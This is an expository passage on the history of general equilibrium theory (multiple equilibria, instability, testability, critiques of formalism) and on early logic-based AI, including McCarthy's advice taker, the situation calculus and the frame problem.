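Anna sells bread and Ben buys it. The price of a loaf quadruples from the first row to the last, and Ben consumes 0.154 fewer loaves, as we would expect. But the higher price makes Anna richer, and she consumes 0.154 more, so the market clears at both prices. Anna is better off in the last row and Ben in the first, and the model does not determine which of the three equilibria will occur.

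Predictions about changes also become fragile. If r were 0.78, about 1 per cent higher, q = 1 would be the only equilibrium. An economist who overestimated r by that much would predict a price of 1 in an economy whose actual price might be 2. In a lecture given in the year of his theorem, Debreu told mathematicians that if equilibria do not vary continuously with the data, the slightest error of observation can lead to entirely different predictions (*Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, 1975). He and others had proved that equilibria do vary continuously around almost every economy, but the example shows how quickly they can move.

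### Prices that never settle

The three equilibria also differ in stability. If Walras's announcer starts with bread slightly more expensive than wine, he finds bread in excess demand and raises its price until it reaches 2. If he starts with bread slightly cheaper, its price falls to 1/2. He therefore reaches q = 1 only if he starts there. With two goods, though, prices always settle, because they can only move up or down a line.

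With three goods, prices may never settle. In Scarf's 1960 example, they circle the equilibrium because their product never changes. At prices of 2, 1 and 1, for instance, the excess demands are 0, 1/6 and −1/6. Each price changes at a rate equal to its excess demand, so the product changes at the rate 0·(1·1) + (1/6)·(2·1) − (1/6)·(2·1) = 0. Scarf proved that this rate is zero at all prices.

The preferences and endowments in that example are extreme, so Scarf constructed others with smooth preferences and mixed endowments. In some of these, prices that start close to the equilibrium move away from it and end up in a loop. He concluded that instability was probably quite common, and Debreu's theorem later gave a reason to agree. Excess demand can be drawn as an arrow at each list of prices, showing which way the announcer will move them. The theorem allows almost any continuous pattern of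 arrows, as long as no price is close to zero. In some patterns prices settle at a single point, while in others they circle, and with four or more goods they can move chaotically.

Scarf offered three interpretations of his examples. Real economies might be unstable in this way, and the instability might even contribute to business cycles. The model of price adjustment might be wrong, since it leaves out saving and interest. Or real consumers might be more alike than those in his examples, in which case economists should restrict preferences and endowments. Later theorists tested how much such restrictions would help.

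### Making consumers more alike

One common restriction is homothetic preferences, meaning that a person who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. This rules out Anna's habit of spending all her extra income on bread, but Mantel proved in 1976 that consumers with homothetic preferences can still generate arbitrary excess demand if their tastes and endowments differ.

Kirman and Koch (1986), in *Market Excess Demand in Exchange Economies with Identical Preferences and Collinear Endowments*, gave all consumers the same preferences and made each endowment a fraction of the economy's total, so that one person might own 1 per cent of every good and another 3 per cent. They could still reproduce any excess demand function wherever no price is close to zero, with any distribution of relative wealth and any large enough number of people. This is possible because people with the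 same preferences can behave quite differently at different incomes, so differences in income can replace the differences in taste in Debreu's economy.

Combining the two restrictions does guarantee a single equilibrium. Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, notes that if all consumers share the same homothetic preferences, the market behaves like one consumer who owns everything. But he shows that there can be several equilibria when preferences are merely similar. Economists can therefore get a well-behaved market by assuming a representative agent, an imaginary consumer whose choices stand in for those of the whole economy. This assumes far more than that everyone is rational, and Alan Kirman attacked the practice.

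A weaker condition on individuals is enough when prices don't affect incomes. Suppose each person obeys the law of demand, which says that price changes and the resulting changes in purchases tend to go in opposite directions. Formally, (p − p′)·(x(p) − x(p′)) < 0 for any two different price lists p and p′. Quah points out that if everyone's wealth is fixed, total demand also has this property. In most economies, prices affect wealth because people earn their incomes by selling things. The exception is an economy in which everyone owns a fraction of the total, as in Kirman and Koch's case. It follows that some of Kirman and Koch's consumers must violate the law of demand even when their incomes don't change.

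From 1983, Werner Hildenbrand looked for regularity in the population instead of the individual. When a household's income is fixed, a rise in the price of bread lowers its demand through the wealth effect by x·∂x/∂m, where x is the amount of bread it buys. This is half the rate at which x² grows with income. The wealth effect therefore lowers average demand whenever the average of x² rises as households get richer, even if some households buy less bread as their incomes grow. To obtain the law of demand for all goods together, Hildenbrand needed the corresponding condition to hold for every combination of goods, which means that households' purchases become more spread out as incomes rise. Economists can check this in surveys of household spending, but they have to assume that poorer households would spend extra income as slightly richer ones do. The result also still assumes that incomes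 do not depend on prices.

Hildenbrand's result is compatible with Debreu's, which shows only that suitable consumers exist for any given function. A strange market requires a particular mixture of people whose oddities reinforce one another. Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002) make this point about a related theorem of their own in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*. Any collective demand can arise from some well-chosen set of preferences, but one can then no longer assume that different people's preferences are uncorrelated. The theorem does not establish how likely such a population is, and evidence about the actual distribution of behaviour could show that it is very unlikely.

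### What better data can refute

The theorem concerns excess demand as a function of prices, but economists normally see prices only when markets have more or less cleared and excess demand is zero. They observe only one point of that function, so the theorem can't by itself establish that the theory fits all possible data. To decide whether it does, we have to specify what economists can observe.

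Suppose we see the same economy in two years, as follows.

| | Loaves | Bottles | Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

Bread is expensive when it is plentiful and cheap when it is scarce. A single rational consumer could not have produced these data. Each year's goods were worth 23 at that year's prices, and the other year's goods would have cost only 16, so she would have had to prefer each bundle to the other.

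Two rational consumers could have produced these data if Anna spent all her income on bread and Ben spent all his on wine. If Anna's income was 20 in the first year and 3 in the second, and Ben's was 3 and then 20, both markets cleared in both years. But suppose we also know that Anna's income was 12 in both years. There were only 3 bottles of wine in the first year, so she bought at least 4.5 loaves. Her first-year bundle would therefore have cost at most 10.5 at the second year's prices, which is less than her income. By the same argument, she could have afforded her second-year bundle in the first year with money left over. Her choices are inconsistent whichever bundles she bought, so the data refute the theory.

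Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. Their data are market prices, individual incomes and the economy's total endowments. They write down the inequalities that consistent choice requires, which include unknowns such as each person's consumption. They then use an algebraic procedure called quantifier elimination to remove the unknowns, leaving conditions that the data alone must satisfy. They also characterize the case of a single consumer, for which prices and total endowments are enough.

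Chiappori and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying how equilibrium prices change when people's endowments change. The set of all pairs of endowments and market-clearing prices is called the equilibrium manifold, and rationality restricts its shape. For example, suppose there are two goods, and a loaf of bread costs twice as much as a bottle of wine. Moving a small fraction of a loaf from Ben to Anna must then change the price twice as much as moving the same fraction of a bottle. Neither transfer changes the total supply, so each affects the price only by making Anna richer and Ben poorer, and the bread transfers twice as much wealth. An economist who knew each person's endowment could look for violations of this restriction.

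Such restrictions can be severe. Chiappori and colleagues give the example of a flexible formula in which the relative price depends on every person's endowment of each good. For ten people, the formula has 39 free coefficients, and the theory reduces them to 12. They also show that if there are at least three goods, and if the way demand varies with income meets some conditions, an economist who knew how prices depend on individual endowments could recover everyone's preferences.

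The restrictions disappear when economists observe only total endowments. Chiappori and colleagues proved that, if there are at least as many people as goods, almost any smooth relation between these totals and prices is locally compatible with rational consumers. This result comes closer than Debreu's to showing that the theory rules nothing out, because it concerns quantities economists can observe.

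Individual data may be of little practical use in a large economy, since one person's endowment hardly affects prices. Chiappori and colleagues concede this and suggest smaller settings. In a village, for instance, researchers can often record each household's crop as well as local prices. A family that divides its resources efficiently also behaves like a small market.

Individual data don't settle every question either. Brown (1996), in *Three Lectures on The Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, reports that utility maximization is testable, but that the local uniqueness of the observed equilibrium and its local stability under Walras's price adjustment are not. This is compatible with the laboratory test of Scarf's example, because the experimenters watched prices move out of equilibrium in a market where they had chosen the traders' incentives.

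### Whether the theory is empirically empty

In 1978 the macroeconomists Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent argued that it is meaningless to look at an economic time series and call it a sign of disequilibrium. Citing Sonnenschein, they conjectured that the hypothesis that such data come from a competitive equilibrium is "without content". They did not treat this as a reason to give up equilibrium models. *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics*, another post on the Uneasy Money blog, objects that a claim with no content is a poor basis for insisting that every economist adopt it. The post also argues that the Arrow–Debreu model has content and is false, because it rules out money, banks, advertising, unsold stock, missing markets and surprises, all of which we observe.

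Lucas and Sargent were writing about market clearing and self-interested choice in general, whereas the blog's list concerns the complete set of markets that Arrow and Debreu assumed, so both sides can be partly right. Anyone can refute the claim that markets are complete by finding one that is missing. But if an economist assumes only that markets clear and consumers are rational, without knowing how many consumers there are or what they are like, data on prices and total quantities will hardly ever refute her. Arrow wrote that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications", but he tied this to people who differ in ways that we cannot specify. With one consumer, or with known incomes, two years of data can be enough to refute the same hypothesis.

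"Empirically empty" thus accurately describes one hypothesis given one kind of data. The limitation is still serious, because macroeconomists mostly have only prices and totals. It also leaves economists without a general argument that an economy has a single equilibrium or that prices will converge to it. Without such an argument, they need evidence about the particular economy to predict how a tax or a bad harvest will change prices.

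*Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) goes further and describes the theorem as the "endpoint" of the attempt to show that a market economy is stable and necessarily maximizes social welfare. This description fits stability, which can't be proved in general without further assumptions, but not welfare, because the first welfare theorem does not depend on how many equilibria there are or whether prices reach them. All three equilibria in the bread and wine example are Pareto optimal.

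General equilibrium theorists proved these limits themselves. Scarf published his examples of instability only six years after the existence proof, and Debreu, who had done more than anyone to axiomatize the theory, proved the definitive version of the 1974 theorem. This counts against the idea that a mathematical framework must make its weaknesses hard to see. Economists who reasoned in words could keep assuming that supply and demand lead to a single stable outcome, and nobody could show exactly what was missing from their argument. Sonnenschein could ask what rationality implies for a market because the axioms defined rationality precisely. But Debreu's answer came twenty years after the existence proof, and by then economists had built a good deal of work on the hope of a different answer.

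## Economists who objected to formalism, 1970 to 1991

Several economists who knew the mathematics well objected to its effect on economics. Wassily Leontief, a Harvard professor and former president of the Econometric Society, did so in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1970 and again in a letter to *Science* in 1982. Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist who had written on the stability of equilibrium in the 1930s, published "The Irrelevance of Equilibrium Economics" in 1972. Alan Kirman, who had helped to prove that giving everyone the same tastes does not make excess demand well behaved, published his critique in 1989. Kaldor mainly attacked false assumptions. Kirman argued that the theory implied too little about markets, and that the usual repair was worse. Leontief also criticized the assumptions, but his most distinctive complaint was that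 economists had stopped gathering facts.

### Assumptions that nobody replaced

Kaldor accepted that a theory may start from unrealistic assumptions if economists later replace them. He compared such assumptions to scaffolding and complained that each new version of general equilibrium theory added more.

Kaldor most wanted to remove the assumption that excludes increasing returns to scale. If an engineer doubles the diameter of a pipeline, the pipe needs about twice as much steel but has four times the cross-section, so each barrel of oil costs less to move. Kaldor thought that such savings were typical of manufacturing and that they made growth cumulative. A region with a slightly larger market has lower costs, which attract more customers, which lower its costs again. Its eventual wealth then depends on its history, and nobody could calculate it from the tastes, technology and resources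 that people started with. Kaldor therefore objected both that the assumption is false and that replacing it changes the conclusion.

In his address, Leontief said that economists check a model's mathematics with great care but have forgotten its assumptions by the time they interpret the results, even though the model's value depends on whether those assumptions are true. He named agricultural economics as a rare field with a healthy balance between theory and observation.

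He was not asking for less mathematics. His own method, input-output analysis, describes an economy by how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a ton of steel takes 0.4 tons of coal to make, and a ton of coal takes 0.1 tons of steel to dig. If customers outside the two industries want 96 tons of steel and no coal, the outputs must satisfy

steel = 0.1 × coal + 96

coal = 0.4 × steel.

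The solution is 100 tons of steel and 40 tons of coal. The extra 4 tons of steel go into digging the coal. For many industries, let x be the list of outputs, d the list of final demands and A the table of input requirements. Then x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix.

The economist can get the 0.4 from an engineer. *Understanding the bitterness of Wassily Leontief* (Carret 2022) describes how Leontief spent much of the 1930s collecting such numbers from engineers and their publications. Leontief said he was filling the "empty boxes" of general equilibrium theory.

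Input-output analysis also makes false assumptions. It holds the 0.4 fixed, though a steelmaker may use less coal when coal becomes expensive. Leontief replied that such substitution matters less the more finely one divides industries, and he asked another economist whether a railway could really replace fuel with workers. Leonid Hurwicz, who had worked at the Cowles Commission, doubted that economists could analyse production and investment successfully while ignoring how people decide what to produce and build. The Cowles economists thus had a theory of choice, which Leontief lacked, but they did not have coefficients they could measure, as he did.

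The economist Tjalling Koopmans, also of Cowles, proposed that theorists should build consistent models and leave the testing to others. Leontief (1958), in *The State of Economic Science*, responded by imagining a team of mathematicians and logicians going through thirty years of economic theory, removing the inconsistencies and correcting every badly derived conclusion. He did not believe that this would fix what was wrong with economics, and he feared that Koopmans's proposal would do more harm than the problems it was meant to solve.

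### Kirman and the representative agent

Kirman (1989), in *The Intrinsic Limits of Modern Economic Theory*, used the results on excess demand to argue that economists had no theoretical justification for assuming that an economy has a single, stable equilibrium. He traced the problem to the theory's assumption that people act independently, which let Debreu build an economy with any excess demand function by choosing each consumer's behaviour without regard to anyone else's. Kirman suggested that economists might get useful theoretical restrictions on market behaviour if they assumed that people behave similarly or that their behaviour depends on what others do.

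Macroeconomists usually just assumed a representative agent. Kirman (2009), in *Economic theory and the crisis*, explains that they did so because a one-person economy has a unique and stable equilibrium, which lets economists work out what a tax would do to it. Anna and Ben's economy has three equilibria, and in each of them the two together consume 2.772 loaves and 2.772 bottles. If one person with ordinary convex, smooth preferences owned all of it, only one price ratio would make her content to consume exactly that, so there would be one equilibrium instead of three. She would also be equally well off whichever of the three prices Anna and Ben's market reached, while Anna prefers one and Ben another.

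Kirman also pointed out, citing work by Michael Jerison, that even when the representative agent reproduces average demand perfectly, its preferences may contradict those of the people it represents. An economist who recommends a policy because it raises the agent's utility may therefore be recommending something those people do not want.

The assumption of a single rational consumer does restore empirical content, because data on prices and total quantities can refute it. This let macroeconomists escape the complaint that their theory ruled nothing out. But the assumption is plainly false, so they needed evidence that it did little harm to the particular forecast or policy they had in mind. A model with only one person is poorly suited to studying a banking crisis, for example, because that person has no one to borrow from or lend to.

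### Evidence of crowding out

For his 1982 letter, Leontief sorted ten years of *American Economic Review* articles into categories. The last row below combines several of them.

| Type of article | 1972–76 | 1977–81 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model without any data | 50.1% | 54.0% |
| Neither mathematics nor data | 21.2% | 11.6% |
| Statistical methodology | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Empirical work, simulations and experiments | 28.1% | 33.9% |

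More than half of the articles in the second period had a model and no data. But the share of empirical work rose between the two periods while the share of analysis in words fell, so the counts don't show that models were displacing empirical research in those years. They support Leontief better on a narrower point, because fewer than 2 per cent of the articles in either period used data that the authors had gathered themselves. The rest of the empirical work relied almost entirely on figures that others had published or produced.

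David Colander and Arjo Klamer looked for the cause in graduate training. "The Making of an Economist" (1987) reported their survey of students at Chicago, Columbia, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Yale, and their follow-up interviews. Of the 212 students who replied to the survey, 65 per cent said that skill at solving problems was very important for getting on the fast track in the profession, and 57 per cent said the same of excellence in mathematics. Only 3 per cent said a thorough knowledge of the economy was very important, and 68 per cent called it unimportant.

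Colander and Klamer's survey is good evidence of what students at leading departments believed their teachers rewarded. It doesn't measure how much the students knew about the economy, or what they thought a good economist ought to know. Colander and Klamer also had no earlier survey to compare it with, so they could not show that students of the 1950s would have answered differently.

The American Economic Association appointed a commission on graduate education, which reported in 1991 after a two-year study. Anne Krueger chaired it, and the members included Arrow, Lucas and Joseph Stiglitz. The American Prospect, a political magazine, remarked that nobody could dismiss such a group as malcontents. The commission surveyed the 91 departments that trained 90 per cent of the country's new PhD economists, and examined 35 of them in depth. It found that programmes taught theory and statistical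 tools with too little connection to real problems, and feared that they were producing economists "skilled in technique but innocent of real economic issues". It wanted students to spend more time applying the tools, but did not propose removing the mathematics.

Mark Blaug, a historian of economic thought, proposed an example of a problem that economists had dropped because it did not fit the notation, which neither the survey nor the commission had done. In *The Formalist Revolution of What Happened to Orthodox Economics*, Blaug (1998) wrote that a revolution had spread through the subject in the 1950s and was complete in the 1960s. He credited Benjamin Ward with noticing it first, in 1972. Blaug's main charge was that economists had abandoned the study of competition as a process. In the everyday sense, a baker competes by cutting her prices or inventing a better loaf. In the Arrow–Debreu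 model she takes the price as given, and all of that activity has already ended. Blaug came to think that economics had become "an intellectual game played for its own sake", a line that *On the problem of formalism in economics* quotes with approval.

*Blaug versus Garegnani on the 'Formalist Revolution'* (2014) accepts that economists stopped studying competition as a process, but blames a change in how they described capital. Earlier theorists treated capital as a single fund that could take the form of looms or lathes as needed, and equilibrium as the position towards which an economy slowly adjusts. In Walras's version, the numbers of looms and lathes are given at the start. Suppose an economy has ten looms and five lathes, and lathes are more profitable. While prices adjust, owners let looms wear out and build lathes, so the equilibrium calculated from ten and five no longer applies.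 If this is right, economists lost the process of competition because of what they chose to take as given, and they could have made the same choice without mathematics.

Increasing returns provide a clearer case of crowding out. Economists had recognized them since Adam Smith and could discuss them in words, but firms with falling unit costs did not fit a theory in which everyone takes prices as given. As a result, leading theorists largely neglected Kaldor's question about why some regions pull ahead. The subject revived after 1977, when Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published a simple model of many firms that each have falling unit costs and some power over their own price. Paul Krugman used that approach to explain trade between similar countries in 1979 and the clustering of industry in 1991. Because a better model ended the neglect, this case supports a complaint about the particular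 framework more than one about mathematics.

### The case for rigour

Debreu answered the general objection to formalism in a 1986 lecture on mathematical form and economic content. He argued that stating every assumption exactly helps readers avoid applying a theory where it does not hold, and makes it harder for political convictions to slip into the reasoning.

In his 1973 lecture "On the Notion of Equilibrium in Economics", Frank Hahn, a general equilibrium theorist at Cambridge, showed how the theory can expose hidden assumptions. His example was the claim that we needn't worry about running out of oil, because its price will rise in time to make people use it properly. Hahn worked out what this claim assumes. In an Arrow–Debreu economy, people can trade today in oil for delivery decades from now, with separate contracts depending on whether somebody has invented a substitute by then.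 Those markets don't exist, so anyone who makes the claim needs some other argument. Hahn thought this negative use of the theory was almost enough to justify it.

Kaldor and Hahn therefore agreed that real economies do not meet the theory's conditions, but disagreed about whether stating those conditions exactly was worth the effort. Hahn's example is a strong defence of having the theorem, but it requires only the theorem and knowledge of which markets exist. It gives less support to the later work on proving that an equilibrium exists under ever weaker assumptions. Debreu himself said in 1986 that mathematics continually pushes theorists toward weaker assumptions, stronger conclusions and greater generality. A theorist can achieve all three without learning anything new about real markets such as the one for oil.

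The framework was also more flexible than some critics acknowledged. In 1970 George Akerlof kept the rational agents but dropped the assumption that buyers and sellers know the same things. If only the seller knows whether a used car is sound, buyers will pay no more than an average car is worth, so owners of good cars withdraw them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the market can shrink to nothing. Akerlof's model contained no data and would have counted against the profession in Leontief's table, but it explained something about real markets that the older theory had excluded.

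Outside pure theory, many economists used models and data together. Biddle and Daniel Hamermesh classified the applied microeconomic articles in five leading journals in three periods between 1951 and 2008. They found that there was a consensus from the 1960s to the early 1990s on using mathematical models of optimization and equilibrium to generate hypotheses and test them. Most applied work before that period was not mathematical, and many applied economists turned away from theory afterward. The complaint that mathematics drove out evidence therefore fits general equilibrium theory much better than the study of wages or schooling.

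### Why the framework lasted

After 1974, economists knew that rationality alone could not guarantee a single stable equilibrium, but many of them, especially in macroeconomics, went on assuming one. The reasons macroeconomists gave in print are the best-documented part of the explanation.

In 1976 Lucas criticized the large statistical models that governments used for forecasting. Their equations summarized how people had behaved under past policies, and people may behave differently under new ones. Suppose households saved most of each past tax cut because the cuts were temporary. A model fitted to those years would predict that they will save most of a permanent cut too, though they may well spend it. Lucas wanted models based on people's aims and constraints, which should change less when policy does. In 1978 he and Sargent insisted on equilibrium models despite Sonnenschein's result.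 By 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had built a model of business cycles around one representative household and compared its fluctuations with American data.

Kirman's claim that economists chose the representative agent to avoid the results on excess demand is harder to establish. The timing fits, and the assumption removes the problem. But Lucas's concern about policy gives an independent reason to model individual choice, and one household was also far easier to compute with than thousands of different ones. *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* also describes Lucas as wanting models that reproduce the observed series and disclaiming any interest in explaining reality. An economist with that view has little reason to worry that no economy contains only one person. However, Lucas's argument about policy requires preferences that stay fixed when policy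 changes. If the representative household's preferences depend on how income is distributed among real people, a policy that redistributes income can change them.

Training and careers probably helped too. Debreu's figures on professors and admission requirements show that mathematical economists had come to dominate leading departments, and the students Colander and Klamer surveyed believed that mathematics led to success. Biddle and Hamermesh found that theorists still earned more than other economists even after applied work had moved away from theory. These findings show that the incentives existed, but not how many people would have studied something else without them. High pay for theorists might also reflect a shortage of people able to do the work.

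Leontief's letter, much of which *Academic Economics* (2022) reprints, blamed senior professors who controlled the training, promotion and research of younger colleagues, and compared their methods with Marine discipline at Parris Island. He wrote as an insider who had spent more than forty years at Harvard, but also as someone whose own programme had lost out in academic economics. Carret reports that academic economists rejected input-output techniques while governments, industries and international organizations adopted them widely. Leontief kept his funding and honours, and won the Nobel Prize in 1973. Work outside the framework could therefore flourish, but largely outside economics departments, and it did little to change what their students learned.

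Weak evidence also made it easy for economists to keep a favoured theory. Solow, in *Economic History and Economics*, explained that many competing hypotheses can roughly fit the same historical data, and that economists would need long records from an economy whose basic workings stayed the same to tell them apart. Economies are rarely stable for that long. Every school faced this problem, so it explains why economists seldom had to give up a theory because of the data, but not why this theory was the established one.

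Kirman found a similar persistence in finance, where the evidence was much better. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 assumed that returns follow a normal distribution, and Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's option-pricing formula of 1973 relied on a closely related assumption. Benoit Mandelbrot had pointed out that large price changes are far more common than these assumptions allow, but his alternative distributions were harder to use. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. If daily changes were normal with a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, nobody should expect such a fall in the lifetime of the universe. Option traders then began to charge more for protection against large falls than the formula implied, but they kept using it to quote prices. They could correct the formula for their own purposes without a better theory, which would have been harder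 for a macroeconomist advising on an untried policy.

The lack of an equally general rival is a plausible further cause, but this is a conjecture. Input-output analysis had no account of individual choice, and Kaldor left his theory of cumulative growth mostly in words. Kirman's proposal to study networks of people who influence one another had a precedent in a 1974 paper by Hans Föllmer, published in the same volume of the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* as Debreu's theorem. Thirty-five years later, Kirman wrote that Föllmer was still too far ahead of his time. A theory of people who interact would have been harder to build than a theory of people who act independently, whatever the system of hiring and promotion, but it might have advanced faster if more economists had worked on it.

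## Logic as the language of artificial intelligence, 1958 to 1991

In November 1958, four years after Arrow and Debreu published their existence proof, John McCarthy presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a symposium in Teddington, near London. He proposed a program, the advice taker, that people could improve by telling it facts. McCarthy and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky described it in a progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. Besides imperative sentences, which are commands like the lines of an ordinary program, the advice taker would accept declarative sentences, which state facts, and deduce from them what to do.

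McCarthy's example was a man at his desk at home who wants to be at the airport. The machine's premises are that his car is also at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that a person with a car can drive anywhere in the county. It deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport.

McCarthy had two reasons for preferring facts to commands. First, a person need state a fact only once for the machine to use it in different tasks. "The car is at home" helps in planning a trip to the airport or a car wash, and in answering a question about where the car is. In an ordinary program, a programmer would have to write that fact into each routine that needed it. Second, people can add a fact without knowing how the program works or what facts it already has.

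The other reason was that sentences of logic have a clear meaning. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski had defined what makes such a sentence true. In logic, a model is an imaginary world that contains an object for each name and a set of objects for each property. A sentence follows from others if it is true in every model where they are all true. We can therefore work out what a set of sentences implies without running any program that uses them.

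McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, turned the proposal into a research programme. They divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solution. They dealt only with the epistemological part. To set the heuristic part aside, they imagined a program that checks proofs supplied by an experimenter, without searching for any itself, and acts once it has verified one.

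McCarthy and Hayes described their machine as a manipulator of facts because people seem, on introspection, to think with facts. They conceded that introspection might be wrong, and that something could behave intelligently without working this way. The main alternative they mentioned was to evolve programs by random mutation in a demanding environment. This approach had achieved little by 1969, and they thought it dangerous because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand might get out of control.

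### The situation calculus

McCarthy and Hayes needed a notation for actions and their effects. In their situation calculus, a *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program has only some facts about it. A *fluent* is anything that can vary between situations, such as whether it is raining in Leeds. The expression result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s.

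Suppose that the only actions are painting things and moving them, an example that comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Two effect axioms describe what the actions do, for any object x, colour c, place p and situation s:

- colour(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s)). After someone paints x in colour c, x has colour c.
- place(x, p, result(move(x, p), s)). After someone moves x to place p, x is at p.

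At the start, in situation S₀, a chair is red and in the house. Anna paints it blue and then carries it into the garden:

S₁ = result(paint(Chair, Blue), S₀)

S₂ = result(move(Chair, Garden), S₁)

From the first axiom we can deduce that the chair is blue in S₁, and from the second that it is in the garden in S₂. But we can't deduce that it is still blue in S₂. Neither axiom rules out a world in which chairs turn green whenever someone moves them, so there are models in which everything we have written is true and the chair in the garden is green. To exclude them, we have to add frame axioms, which state what an action leaves alone:

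- colour(x, c, s) → colour(x, c, result(move(y, p), s)). If x has colour c, it still has that colour after someone moves x or anything else.
- place(x, p, s) → place(x, p, result(paint(y, c), s)). If x is at p, it is still there after someone paints something.

We also need to say that painting the chair doesn't change the table's colour, and that moving the chair doesn't move the table.

### The frame problem

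McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person can start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. They wrote down the premises that seemed necessary, such as that the caller has a telephone and a book, that the book lists the other person, and that the other person is at home. The conclusion didn't follow, because nothing they had written implied that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They repaired the proof by adding both facts to the axiom about looking up numbers, and admitted that the repair was "quite ad hoc".

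They estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. Soutchanski's lecture *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025), which draws on slides by the logician Raymond Reiter, doubles the figure by counting two axioms for each action and fluent. One states that the fluent stays true if it was true, and the other that it stays false if it was false. With A actions and F fluents, this makes about 2 × A × F axioms, or 20,000 for 100 of each. If each action changes only two fluents, about 200 axioms describe all the changes, and nearly all the rest state that a fluent stays the same.

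The frame axioms also have exceptions. Moving a chair does change its colour if Anna drops it into a vat of paint. An author who adds this exception has to rewrite the axiom and can never be sure that it is the last exception.

Programmers could easily avoid this problem by keeping a program's facts in a database and, after each action, rewriting only the ones that the action changed. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and most programs that reasoned with symbols used some version of it. McCarthy and Hayes themselves suggested something similar, which was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame", state which ones an action changes, and presume that the others stay the same.

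The number of axioms was therefore a problem for people who wanted every conclusion to follow by deduction from explicit sentences. Others could avoid it by building the assumption of no change into the program's code, but they would give up part of what McCarthy wanted from logic, because no sentence would state the assumption and nobody could check it, or reason about when it fails, without studying the program. A simple database also works best when the program's information is complete. If the program has only the information that the key is either in the drawer or in a coat, there is no single entry to rewrite.

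### The philosophers' frame problem

Daniel Dennett in 1978 and Jerry Fodor in 1983 used the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a robot can know which of its beliefs to reconsider after it acts. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard has to update the location of the cup but not the temperature of the room or the location of the teapot. If there was a spoon in the cup, it also has to update the location of the spoon. Checking every belief after every movement would take too long if the robot knew as much as a person does.

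The sleeping-dog strategy makes updating fast, but somebody must first have worked out that moving a cup can move a spoon. Fodor compared the robot to Hamlet, who doesn't know when to stop thinking. He held that there is no preset limit on what might be relevant to an action, just as any fact might bear on a scientific theory. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone must first see that the two subjects bear on the problem.

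The two problems can have separate solutions. The technical problem is how to state briefly in logic that most things stay the same. Someone could solve it and still not know which things those are. An engineer who never uses logic has no frame axioms to write, but she may still have to decide what her robot should take into account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reasonable answer to the wider problem by lowering the standard. People often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, as beginners at chess discover, so a robot that stops thinking too soon is no worse than we are. Accepting this answer means giving up the ideal of a reasoner who draws every relevant conclusion. Engineers must still make the robot stop at a sensible point, and Fodor complained that appeals to human limits often skip this task.

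Fodor also attacked the premise that most actions leave most things unchanged. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so turning the refrigerator off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The example doesn't make the technical problem harder, because it is easy to write in logic. But it shows that the rule "assume nothing changes" works only if the properties it applies to are well chosen, and whoever writes the axioms has to choose them first.

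### The Naive Physics Manifesto

Patrick Hayes thought that researchers would learn to formalize knowledge well only by working on a large scale. He circulated his "Naive Physics Manifesto" in 1978 and published it in 1985. McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, written after he had lost faith in the programme, describes the manifesto as a call for an all-out effort to formalize common-sense knowledge in first-order logic. This is the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", applied to individual objects. Hayes wanted axioms for what everyone knows about shapes, materials, movement, heat and liquids, rather than for the small artificial worlds researchers had been using, such as a table with a few blocks on it.

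Hayes began with liquids, which are difficult because we can't keep track of them as we do a chair. Coffee poured from two cups into a jug is no longer two things. Hayes described the space inside a container and treated the coffee as whatever liquid occupies it. He also replaced situations with "histories", which are pieces of space that last for a period of time. Two histories can affect each other only where they meet. So if Ben spills coffee in the kitchen, we don't need an axiom saying that the chair in the garden is still blue, but we do need to know that the coffee doesn't reach the garden.

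Hayes put off writing programs. He argued that Tarski's account of meaning would let researchers study a large body of knowledge without tying it to any program that used it. They could compare the axioms with what they knew about spilled coffee, and correct the axioms where the two disagreed. Koopmans had similarly wanted economic theorists to leave the testing to others. Both groups of theorists gained time to work on hard questions properly, but lost a way to find out early if the work was going wrong. According to McDermott, the Manifesto inspired a small community, but the work Hayes proposed in it was far more than a small community could do.

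### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Exceptions still made such axioms hard to write. McCarthy and Hayes had listed ways the telephone call could fail. Someone might have torn the page out of the book or inked over the number, the caller might be blind, or the telephone system might be out of order. They could extend the list indefinitely, so they could not write an axiom that excluded everything on it.

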